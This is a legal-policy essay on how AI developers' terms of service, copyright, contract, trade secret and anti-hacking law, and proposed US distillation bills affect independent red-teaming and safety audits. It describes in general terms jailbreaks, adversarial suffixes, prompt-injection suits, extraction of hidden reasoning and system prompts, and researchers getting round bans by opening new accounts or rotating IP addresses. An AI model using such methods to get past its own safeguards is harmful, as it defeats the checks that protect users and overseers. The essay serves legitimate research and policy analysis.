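Some of the policies have since changed. Anthropic now tells users they can appeal a suspension, and its usage policy lists the penalties, from a warning to loss of the account. OpenAI still allows appeals, and under the 2025 version of its API contract it would normally try to notify customers before suspending them. But its ban on unsolicited safety testing is hard to reconcile with the protection it offered academic safety researchers in 2024. Davidson and colleagues describe Google's terms as still broad and vague in late 2025.

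Meta's position in 2024 was unusual because anyone could download Llama 2 and test it without an account. Meta controlled use of the model through its license. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta could revoke the right to use even a downloaded model, and that anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation lost access under the license.

### What companies have done to testers

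The best-documented suspensions are Midjourney's. The artist Reid Southen found what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it harder to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues, so this version of events comes from someone directly involved.

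Midjourney also changed its terms, writing that if a user knowingly infringes someone's intellectual property and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see this as a way to deter research into copyright. The clause is about infringement, but someone who deliberately generates copyrighted characters to show that the tool can produce them could look like an infringer.

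They also know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. That is a good reason, but readers can't tell how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had done, or whether they got their accounts back.

In 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who had asked its new reasoning models about their hidden reasoning. OpenAI now forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or bypassing safeguards. Simply asking a model about its reasoning may therefore be acceptable, but a researcher who uses a jailbreak to check whether the visible summary matches the hidden reasoning would probably break the rule.

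The most serious public accusation was against the New York Times, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. In February 2024, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by arguing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for the lawsuit. The Times wasn't acting as an ordinary safety auditor, but red-teamers also prompt a model until it does something it shouldn't, so they had reason to notice that OpenAI called this hacking.

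These cases show that developers have suspended, warned and accused people who tested their models. None of them is a lawsuit by an AI developer against a good-faith safety researcher. Longpre and colleagues argue that legal risk is real, but their examples of action against researchers come from computer security and social media.

Developers can reply that they rarely use these powers against honest researchers, and that they need broad rules because they can't judge a user's intent from the requests they receive. A request for a phishing email looks the same from a criminal or an academic. The evidence supports much of this. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and they list more than a dozen published studies of attacks on released models. They also accept that developers would struggle to separate research from misuse without significant cost.

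Lax enforcement doesn't necessarily mean that a company tolerates research. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that little had been done about people who used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of women and children, although xAI had said it would suspend them. The evidence of lax enforcement at OpenAI is from 2024, before large distillation campaigns led companies to look harder for suspicious accounts. Companies find it hardest to judge a user's intent before a suspension. Afterwards, a researcher can produce a research plan, an ethics approval and a draft paper, which a company with a working appeals process can consider.

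### The chilling effect

A rule can discourage research even if the developer never enforces it. Longpre and colleagues attribute this chilling effect to weak legal and technical protection and to uncertainty about what is acceptable. Researchers often risk losing much more than the project that breaks the rule. If a university group runs ten studies from one account, a single jailbreak experiment puts all ten at risk.

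The researchers they spoke to described several ways of reducing that risk. Many wait for someone else to try a method first and then stay close to what that person did. Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others delay publication or share their results only with close contacts, which leaves the public and other researchers unaware of the flaws they found. Much of the work uses Llama models, partly because nobody can close a researcher's account for testing a downloaded copy. As a result, the hosted models that most people use may get less scrutiny.

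It is hard to say how large the effect is. Researchers have other reasons to choose a downloadable model, such as access to its internals. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who decided not to do safety research, the group a chilling effect would have stopped. Davidson and colleagues did not interview affected researchers and list this as future work. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social media platform X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them, but they have no similar count for AI models.

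## Who owns a model's outputs, and can ownership stop an audit?

Researchers who avoid risky tests for fear of a lawsuit can't be sure how it would end. In the United States, a developer would struggle to win by claiming to own the outputs, because most of the text a language model generates probably has no owner. The developer would have a better chance suing the auditor for breach of contract, but federal courts disagree about whether a contract can restrict the copying of text that copyright law doesn't protect. Trade secret law mainly protects what users never see. Bills in Congress could strengthen developers' position by adding federal penalties for some breaches of their terms.

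Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley examine most of these claims in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They think courts may well refuse to enforce many of the terms, especially anti-distillation clauses. They also note that, as of 2025, developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order against a user who broke the terms.

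### Copyright

To win a copyright case, a developer would have to prove that it owns a valid copyright in the text and that the auditor copied protected parts of it. Proving the first is the difficult part, because US law protects only works with a human author. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2025. Thaler had named the machine as the only author, so the courts didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough for copyright.

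The Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over an output to make them its author, although people can own what they add to or change in the output. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist in its earlier guidance. A user who asks for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare, for example, doesn't choose the rhymes or the words.

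The developer has an even weaker claim than the user, since it had no part in the user's request. Most developers don't claim to own outputs. In the terms that Henderson and Lemley compared, OpenAI assigned to the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output, and Google said it would not claim ownership. Anthropic made a similar assignment "subject to your compliance with our Terms". A red-teamer who breaks those terms might not receive the assignment, but loses nothing if Anthropic had no copyright to assign.

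The auditor's own prompts, if they are creative enough, are the part of an audit transcript most likely to have an owner. Some outputs also contain other people's work, such as a newspaper article that the model has memorized. If an auditor publishes that output, the newspaper could sue for copying its text, even if the developer doesn't object.

The auditor's main defense would be fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the market for the original. Quoting a few paragraphs to prove that a model has memorized an article is much easier to defend than posting the whole article. The same defense would help if a court decided that a developer owned its model's outputs. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), the Supreme Court explained that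 copyright doesn't protect an owner from losing sales to effective criticism.

Text written by people is different. Ross, a legal research startup that has since closed, trained its system on material from Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write summaries of court decisions. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning. The ruling does little to help a developer claim ownership of outputs that no human wrote.

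An auditor who downloads a model copies its weights as well as its outputs, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers weights either. Weights are functional numbers that come from automated training, and programmers don't choose them individually. Nor are they a translation of something a programmer wrote. That distinguishes them from object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which developers could cite because courts protect it even though people can't read it. If Henderson and Lemley are right, an auditor who keeps testing a downloaded Llama model after Meta withdraws permission may be breaking a contract but isn't infringing a copyright. Meta did send copyright takedown requests when copies of its first Llama model spread online, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests.

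### Contract

To recover damages for breach of contract, a developer has to prove that the auditor agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused the developer a loss.

American courts are fairly quick to find that users agreed to a site's terms. Henderson and Lemley describe a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, under which the result depends on what the user saw. Terms bind users who had to click to accept them, but not if they were merely available somewhere on the site. A notice beside the sign-in button falls in between. ChatGPT used a notice of this kind when Henderson and Lemley checked, and new Claude users had to accept its terms. An auditor who uses an API has an account and will rarely be able to deny having agreed.

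Someone who tests a service without logging in has a better argument. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a California court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that collected public Facebook and Instagram posts, because the company could collect them without an account. *Putting GenAI on Notice* argues for a rule that would help site owners in such cases. Under that rule, if a bot copies a website's terms along with its other pages, the bot's operator would have actual notice of the terms and would have to follow them.

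A developer will find it harder to prove loss than to prove that an auditor agreed to its terms. If the developer doesn't own the model's outputs, it can't easily claim a lost licensing fee for copying them, and Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to calculate. The developer might instead claim the sales it lost after a damaging report. It would have to show that the breach caused the loss, but customers may have left because of what the report revealed.

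American courts have been wary of such claims. In Food Lion v. ABC (1999), reporters lied on job applications to film unsafe food handling in a supermarket. The Fourth Circuit held that the supermarket could not recover damages for the effects of the broadcast unless it met the constitutional standard for defamation, which requires a false statement. The supermarket had sued over fraud, trespass and disloyalty by employees, so a court could treat a broken contract differently. The clause requiring Claude app users to cover Anthropic's costs may be the more practical threat, since a researcher could owe legal fees even if the company proved little other harm.

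A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If an auditor publishes a set of transcripts, a second team can download and reanalyze them without accepting the developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley note that a competitor could likewise train a model on them. The developer might still sue the first auditor for sharing the text or for helping someone else break the contract, although Henderson and Lemley found that AI companies generally don't forbid users to share outputs. If the developer owned the copyright in the transcripts, it could sue everyone who copied them.

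### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, some state claims. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work. A state claim survives if it requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

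Section 301(a) can cover material that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley quote the Sixth Circuit's statement that the law's "shadow" is broader than "the wing of its protection". They argue this makes sense because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a company shouldn't be able to take that freedom away with a form contract. They expect the same reasoning to apply to AI outputs. But in Dunlap v. G&L Holding, the Eleventh Circuit held that section 301(a) doesn't cover ideas. Henderson and Lemley call that decision inconsistent with the statute. A court that followed it might not apply section 301(a) to AI outputs.

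Three cases show how much depends on the court.

In **ProCD v. Zeidenberg** (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license restricting the use of telephone listings, even on the assumption that copyright did not protect them. ProCD sold a database of the listings on disc, with a license in the package that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought it and put the listings online. The court reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, so the rights it creates are not equivalent to copyright, which binds everybody. Many courts have followed the decision, and under its approach copyright law almost never preempts a contract.

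In **ML Genius v. Google** (Second Circuit, 2022), Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of taking the transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results, drawing visitors away from Genius. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that the claim was really about controlling reproduction and was therefore preempted. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. However, the decision was a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts as a full opinion would.

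In **X Corp. v. Bright Data** (Northern District of California, 2024), X sued Bright Data for collecting public posts from X and selling the data. Judge William Alsup used a different test, conflict preemption, under which a state claim fails if it obstructs the purposes of a federal law. He rejected X's claims over scraping and selling the data for three reasons. X's users had licensed it to show their posts, but not to stop others from copying them. Enforcing X's terms would have prevented people from relying on fair use. It would also have let X control material that Congress had left unprotected, such as user names and counts of likes.

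The second reason matters to auditors because a contract could otherwise forbid quotation that fair use allows. *Contractual Override* (2025), an article about contracts that take away copyright exceptions, notes that the Copyright Act grants owners their exclusive rights "subject to" a series of exceptions, the first of which is fair use.

Alsup's decision isn't binding on other courts, and it didn't end the case. In November 2024, he let X proceed with an amended claim that scraping had damaged its service by causing server failures and delays. An AI developer could bring a similar claim only if an audit disrupted its computers, which is unlikely if the auditor stays within the rate limits.

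An auditor might publish 69,000 answers from a bias test despite a contract that forbids publication. If the developer sued in the Second Circuit, the auditor could argue that the claim is about reproducing text, as in Genius. In a court that follows ProCD, the claim would probably survive this objection, but the developer would still have to prove a loss.

A suit over jailbreaking is harder to defend against on these grounds, because the developer's complaint is about how the auditor used the model. Henderson and Lemley think "responsible use" terms are more likely to survive than restrictions on competition, because responsible-use terms often protect interests outside copyright, such as privacy or public safety. They don't analyze jailbreaking bans in this part of their argument, but such bans seem closer to responsible-use terms than to restrictions on copying. If so, their argument helps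 distillers more than red-teamers, because they consider the ban on training competing models most likely to fail, while the jailbreaking ban, which restricts red-teaming most, may be one of the easier terms to defend.

### How much protection does the "mirage" give researchers?

Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably own neither their models' weights nor the outputs, so they can't sue for copyright infringement. If they sue for breach of contract instead, federal law may bar the claim as an attempt to recreate the missing copyright. Antitrust law may also stop them from selling access on the condition that customers don't compete with them. They add that even a valid contract doesn't bind third parties.

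They also think developers have a reason not to test these questions in court. AI companies collected much of their training data from websites, perhaps sometimes against the sites' terms, and many defend this as fair use. A developer that sued someone for training on its outputs would have to defend the kind of restriction it wants courts to ignore when websites impose it. *Shadow Derivatives* supports the policy behind their position, arguing that copyright deliberately excludes even valuable systems and methods to preserve competition and let others build on functional knowledge.

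One could reply that ProCD is still influential. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey by the law professor Guy Rub, which found that five federal circuits, including the Ninth, followed ProCD's approach. But Henderson and Lemley now count the Second and Sixth Circuits against ProCD, and "perhaps" the Ninth. The uncertainty about the Ninth matters a lot to researchers because that circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

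The preemption argument is also weaker for negotiated contracts. Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Evaluators hired by a developer usually sign an agreement of that kind, and courts would be more likely to enforce its limits on publication. Preemption therefore gives these evaluators the least protection, although they have the most access. A developer could argue that preemption is also less likely to protect paid API customers, because they promised to pay. But that argument is strongest when a customer refuses to pay, and red-teamers have usually paid for their API use.

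Terms can also govern behavior without reaching a court. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) argues that suppliers may settle the debates over AI through their terms of service, including who owns outputs and who is liable for infringement. Suppliers can also change those terms unilaterally. A court might strike out a clause years later, but that is little help to a researcher who needs access soon. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can cut off users whether or not courts would enforce the terms, and recommend that developers rely more on technical measures.

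They acknowledge that if courts refuse to enforce responsible-use terms, developers will have fewer ways to prevent harm. They propose that legislatures decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. That would help auditors if the resulting laws distinguished research from misuse, but the current distillation bills do this poorly.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a developer would have to show that the auditor acquired, used or disclosed such information wrongfully. The Act defines "improper means" to include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it).

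A model's ordinary answers fail the first requirement because the developer sells them to anyone who opens an account, and usually lets customers show them to others. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, the developer can't claim that as a secret just because it dislikes the publicity. The weights, unpublished safety tests and hidden reasoning traces can still be secret. The developer would have a more plausible claim against an auditor who published a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a reasoning trace obtained with a jailbreak. The auditor could answer that the developer didn't adequately protect a secret the model reveals in response to a few clever questions, or that asking the questions was reverse engineering.

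Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether training a rival on a model's outputs counts as reverse engineering in the traditional sense. They think a 2024 experiment comes closer to that sense. In it, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a closed model's outputs to recover the exact values of part of the model.

Developers' contracts forbid reverse engineering, and courts are split on whether such bans are enforceable. Even where a ban is enforceable, a developer that proves a breach of contract has not necessarily proved a trade secret claim. A promise not to study a product differs from a promise to keep it secret, though a developer would argue that breaking either one is improper. Henderson and Lemley oppose letting terms of service override the exception for reverse engineering that Congress wrote into the Act, because it would mean very little if every customer had to give up that right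 by clicking a box.

No court appears to have ruled on whether someone can steal a language model's trade secrets by querying it. Compulife v. Newman gives developers some hope. In that case, competitors used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a free website. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2020 that this could be misappropriation of the underlying database, even though anyone could look up an individual quote. In 2024, it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated the trade secret. A developer could make the same argument against someone who collects millions of answers to distill its model. The argument fits an audit less well, because a sample of answers used to measure bias in medical advice can't replace the model.

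Companies have mostly used trade secret law against people with inside knowledge, and their suits target competitors and former employees. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growth in these suits to competition for engineers and the scarcity of other intellectual property protection for AI. The suits aren't easy to win. A judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The auditors most at risk are therefore those who work under a confidentiality agreement and see unreleased models or internal documents.

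### Europe and Britain

EU copyright law also requires a human author's creative choices, but the absence of copyright can leave more room for contracts there than in New York. In a result almost the reverse of Genius, the EU's Court of Justice held in Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015) that the user rights in the EU's database law don't apply to a database that has neither copyright nor the EU's special protection for databases. The owner of such a database may therefore restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

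Other EU rules favor auditors. Research organizations may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't take away that right. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, testing a publicly available product is a lawful way to learn a secret. The directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

Outputs are more likely to have an owner under British law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works that have no human author, and gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work. It is unclear whether that would be the developer or the user, or whether chatbot text is original enough to qualify. Even if developers owned the outputs, they couldn't use a contract to prevent fair quotation, or to stop researchers with lawful access from copying the text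 for computational analysis in non-commercial research.

### The distillation bills

Congress is considering laws that would make some breaches of developers' terms a federal matter. The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House on April 15. The legislation tracker The Lobby (2026) reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, and another tracker, Congress Docket (2026), dates the vote to April 22. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

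As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also get around access controls (including contractual ones), use false or unauthorized credentials, or break a term that specifically forbids using outputs to develop another model.

An audit that only tests a model and publishes the results doesn't fit this definition, because its purpose isn't to build or improve another model. But officials may infer the purpose from the volume and structure of the queries, their focus on particular capabilities, and the coordinated use of several accounts, and a large bias audit has some of these features. An auditor comes closer to the definition if they train a model on the transcripts, for instance to detect biased answers, or give the transcripts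 to another company to improve its safeguards.

The bill has no general exemption for research. It excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, has the owner's express authorization or falls within a "permitted exception", which it doesn't define. Its opening section calls authorized training "a legitimate research method", so the developer decides which research is legitimate. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, offered a more generous standard in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describing researchers' distillation as legitimate so long as they aren't trying to create commercial competitors to the company's models.

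The Senate's version, S. 5252, has a nearly identical definition and the same exclusion. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, would be harsher on those it covers. A third proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would leave the definition to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

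| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | S. 5252 (BLADE Act), as introduced | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | House committee approved an amended version in April 2026 | Introduced August 5, 2026; now with the Senate Banking Committee | House bill announced in October 2026 |
| Forbidden act | Unauthorized extraction to build or improve another model | Nearly the same | None; NIST would define a distillation attack |
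| Who it targets | Foreign people and entities | Foreign people and entities, but nobody located in the US | Entities tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and others NIST designates |
| Research | Exempt only with permission or under a "permitted exception" | The same | Standards would be voluntary |
| Consequences | Public list of attackers; possible export restrictions and sanctions | Public list; mandatory export restrictions and sanctions, which the president may waive | Guidance on preventing attacks |

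Both extraction bills focus on China and Russia, but they also cover a foreign person from any country who carries out a model extraction attack. A university group in Zurich that trained a bias detector on Claude's outputs without permission could arguably be covered, though it would be an odd target for sanctions. A group at an American university is safer because the U.S. Senate text counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, whatever their nationality. The House text as introduced uses "United States person" without defining it.

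In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill but wants Congress to change the definition. In July, after the committee vote, she objected that the definition still relied heavily on terms of service, which differ between companies, change often and forbid much that poses little risk. She wants it to target account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and wants the bill to include explicit safe harbors for academic research and legitimate security testing. She would also require a public summary of the evidence against anyone on the list of attackers, because the government would probably rely on what AI companies told it.

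One argument for new legislation is that existing law may not be enough. Maldonado doubts that anti-hacking and trade secret law can stop large, state-backed campaigns, and the White House has declared foreign distillation a national security threat in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Henderson and Lemley also want legislation to govern what private terms govern now. But the two extraction bills would write those private terms into federal law. A clause could then help put a foreign researcher on a federal list even if a court might refuse to enforce it against them.

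## Can anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law reach an audit?

Two existing federal laws give developers claims that don't depend on owning a model's outputs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes people who break into computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Neither is likely to apply to an auditor who tests a model through a valid account, even if the auditor uses jailbreaks and violates the terms of service. An auditor who returns after a ban faces more legal risk, mainly under the CFAA.

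### What counts as unauthorized access

The CFAA's main provision applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A simple violation can bring up to a year in prison, and some aggravated ones up to five. The computer's owner can also sue, but must show at least $5,000 in damages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California has a similar law without that minimum.

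Three court decisions have made it much less likely that a breach of a website's terms will by itself count as unauthorized access. Researchers used to worry that courts would treat any breach this way, which would have let companies create crimes by rewriting their contracts.

In **Sandvig v. Barr** (2020), university researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job postings to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that the CFAA couldn't be used against them. Judge John Bates held that breaking a public website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer risked prosecution under that law.

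**Van Buren v. United States** (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the CFAA. It held that people exceed their authorized access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, so having a bad motive isn't enough. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't enter. It applied the same test to "without authorization", which covers people who have no right to enter the computer at all. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contractual limits do too.

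In **hiQ v. LinkedIn** (2022), hiQ had kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably didn't apply, because anyone could open those pages without a password. That ruling was preliminary. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

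### Three auditors

The researcher who tests whether a chatbot's fraud filter works in Zulu has a valid account, so the developer has let her in. If she uses a jailbreak to get a phishing email, the model writes that email in response to her request, so she hasn't taken it from a closed part of the computer. The developer could argue that its classifier is a gate, but a classifier screens the wording of requests and doesn't close off part of the computer. The argument would be stronger if she extracted the system prompt or another customer's data, which the developer already stores and tries to keep from users.

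OpenEvidence (2025), a medical AI company, has made a claim of this kind against competitors. It accused one of them, Pathway, of dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs designed to get past a model's restrictions) and called them cyberattacks. Its lawyer invoked the CFAA, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had opened accounts under false pretenses to benchmark Pathway's product. Henderson and Lemley had found no developer that sued a user over its terms. These suits are an exception, but the defendants were rivals, not auditors.

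OpenEvidence's lawsuits against competitors have produced little guidance. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. It then settled with Veracity Health, leaving only the Doximity suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

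An auditor who opens **several accounts to test for discrimination**, say ten with different names and ages, is doing nearly what the researchers in Sandvig planned. Sandvig doesn't bind courts in California, but the Supreme Court's reasoning in Van Buren supports the same conclusion. The Court objected to a broad reading of the CFAA partly because it would make a criminal of anyone who used a pseudonym on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit had also held in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) that breaching a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. The auditor would be in a weaker position if the developer checked identities and she used a forged document or someone else's, because she would then have got past a real check on who may enter.

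**For an auditor who returns after a ban**, a different part of the Power Ventures decision is relevant. Power was a website that let people manage their social media accounts in one place. It accessed Facebook with its users' permission, and continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. The court held that Facebook had revoked permission, so Power's later access was unauthorized. Facebook met the $5,000 requirement by counting the cost of the time its employees spent investigating and responding. A developer that assigned engineers to track down a banned red-teamer could reach that sum quickly.

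A notice that closes an account and tells the user not to come back looks a lot like Facebook's letter. Borrowing a colleague's login may not help the auditor. In United States v. Nosal (2016), a company had revoked a former employee's access, and his associates used a current employee's password to get into its database. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction. The auditor's best counterargument is hiQ, where LinkedIn's letter made little difference because the pages were public. That reasoning could protect someone who tests a chatbot without logging in, but it is much less useful for an API, which requires a key.

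A recent case shows how far companies may try to extend Power Ventures. Amazon told Perplexity to stop its AI browser from shopping on Amazon for users, then sued. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on Power Ventures in granting an injunction in March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" the computer. The court concluded that the user does, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The Institute had filed a brief against Amazon's broader reading.

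The ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) could help a group that gives volunteers software for testing chatbots through their own accounts, because the volunteers would be the ones accessing the service. It does not help a banned auditor who logs in again herself. The opinion sent the case back to the trial court, so it is not over.

### Locks on copyrighted works

A person can violate Section 1201 without infringing a copyright. Its basic rule forbids circumventing a technical measure, such as the encryption on a DVD, that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, unless the copyright owner has authorized it. A separate rule forbids supplying other people with tools for circumvention.

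Researchers worry about it partly because of its penalties. A copyright owner can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving any loss. If a court treated each of 200 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the total would be between $40,000 and $500,000.

It isn't obvious what copyrighted work a refusal filter protects. The outputs it blocks probably have no owner, and copyright may or may not cover the model. The software around the model is probably copyrighted, but getting a forbidden answer doesn't necessarily give a user any more access to that software than getting a permitted one.

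Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is hurting lawful uses or is likely to within the next three years. An exemption lets people get past a digital lock themselves, but doesn't let them distribute tools for doing it.

### The request for an AI research exemption

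In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how other supporters widened the request. HackerOne (which runs bug bounty programs), the Hacking Policy Council (which campaigns for legal protection of security research) and a company called OpenPolicy wanted it to include other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement, and Weiss agreed. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover non-generative AI systems.

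The supporters first called this "alignment" research. Kevin Klyman and other academics proposed "trustworthiness" as a broader and more common term, and the Council adopted it. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research. Shayne Longpre, the safe harbor paper's lead author, was on the panel at the April hearing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024).

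The organizations that opposed the request were ACT, an association of app makers; DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. No AI model developer opposed it. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for any device containing AI would cover Blu-ray players. ACT thought policymakers should settle such questions elsewhere. The most effective objection was that the researchers hadn't identified a lock. Steven Englund, who represented the copyright owners, told the hearing that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, the Office couldn't help, because it had no power to excuse a breach of contract.

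### The refusal

The Register thought the researchers' work was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but she recommended refusing the exemption. She limited her analysis to generative AI on companies' own servers, because the supporters had given no example of Section 1201 hindering research on downloaded models. The final rule, which took effect on October 28, 2024, followed her recommendation.

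Her main reason was that an exemption would not solve the problem. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that the research was restricted by "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms". A company could still close accounts, limit purchases or change a model in the middle of a test. The Register cited the researchers' own evidence, a statement by Longpre and colleagues that legal safe harbors don't prevent suspensions.

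She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything, and considered each kind of restriction separately.

**Account bans.** A login system is an access control, so hacking into one could violate Section 1201. But someone who responds to a ban by opening a new account or using a colleague's account enters a valid password. Most federal trial courts that have considered this say it isn't circumvention, even if the person had no right to use the password.

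**Rate limits.** A rate limit differs from a lock because the user only has to wait, rather than supply something such as a password. Researchers told the Office that they used programs that pause for longer after each error. The Register noted that this complies with the limit and that OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it. Other researchers rotated IP addresses, which makes requests appear to come from different places. The Register thought this probably wasn't circumvention either, but called the evidence thin.

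The Register considered filters, system prompts and refusal training, none of which requires a password or similar step before a user can reach the system. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, and the prompt may defeat a filter's purpose without disabling the filter. She thought the adversarial suffix, a string of apparently random text that makes a model comply, came closest to ordinary circumvention, but she doubted that even this would qualify.

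The evidence of harm didn't persuade the Register. *MasterKey* had scaled back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. She accepted this as some evidence that those measures hinder research, but the paper didn't say that fear of Section 1201 had stopped anyone from getting around them. She treated Southen's dispute with Midjourney the same way, since he had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and Midjourney hadn't threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

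The Register was right that an exemption wouldn't have restored Southen's accounts. But his case is weak evidence that bans do little harm, because Midjourney also banned his two extra accounts. She also wanted examples of research that the law had deterred, but abandoned studies rarely leave a record. She replied that nobody has an objective reason to fear a claim that would probably fail, and added that an exemption might do harm by implying that research outside its terms was illegal.

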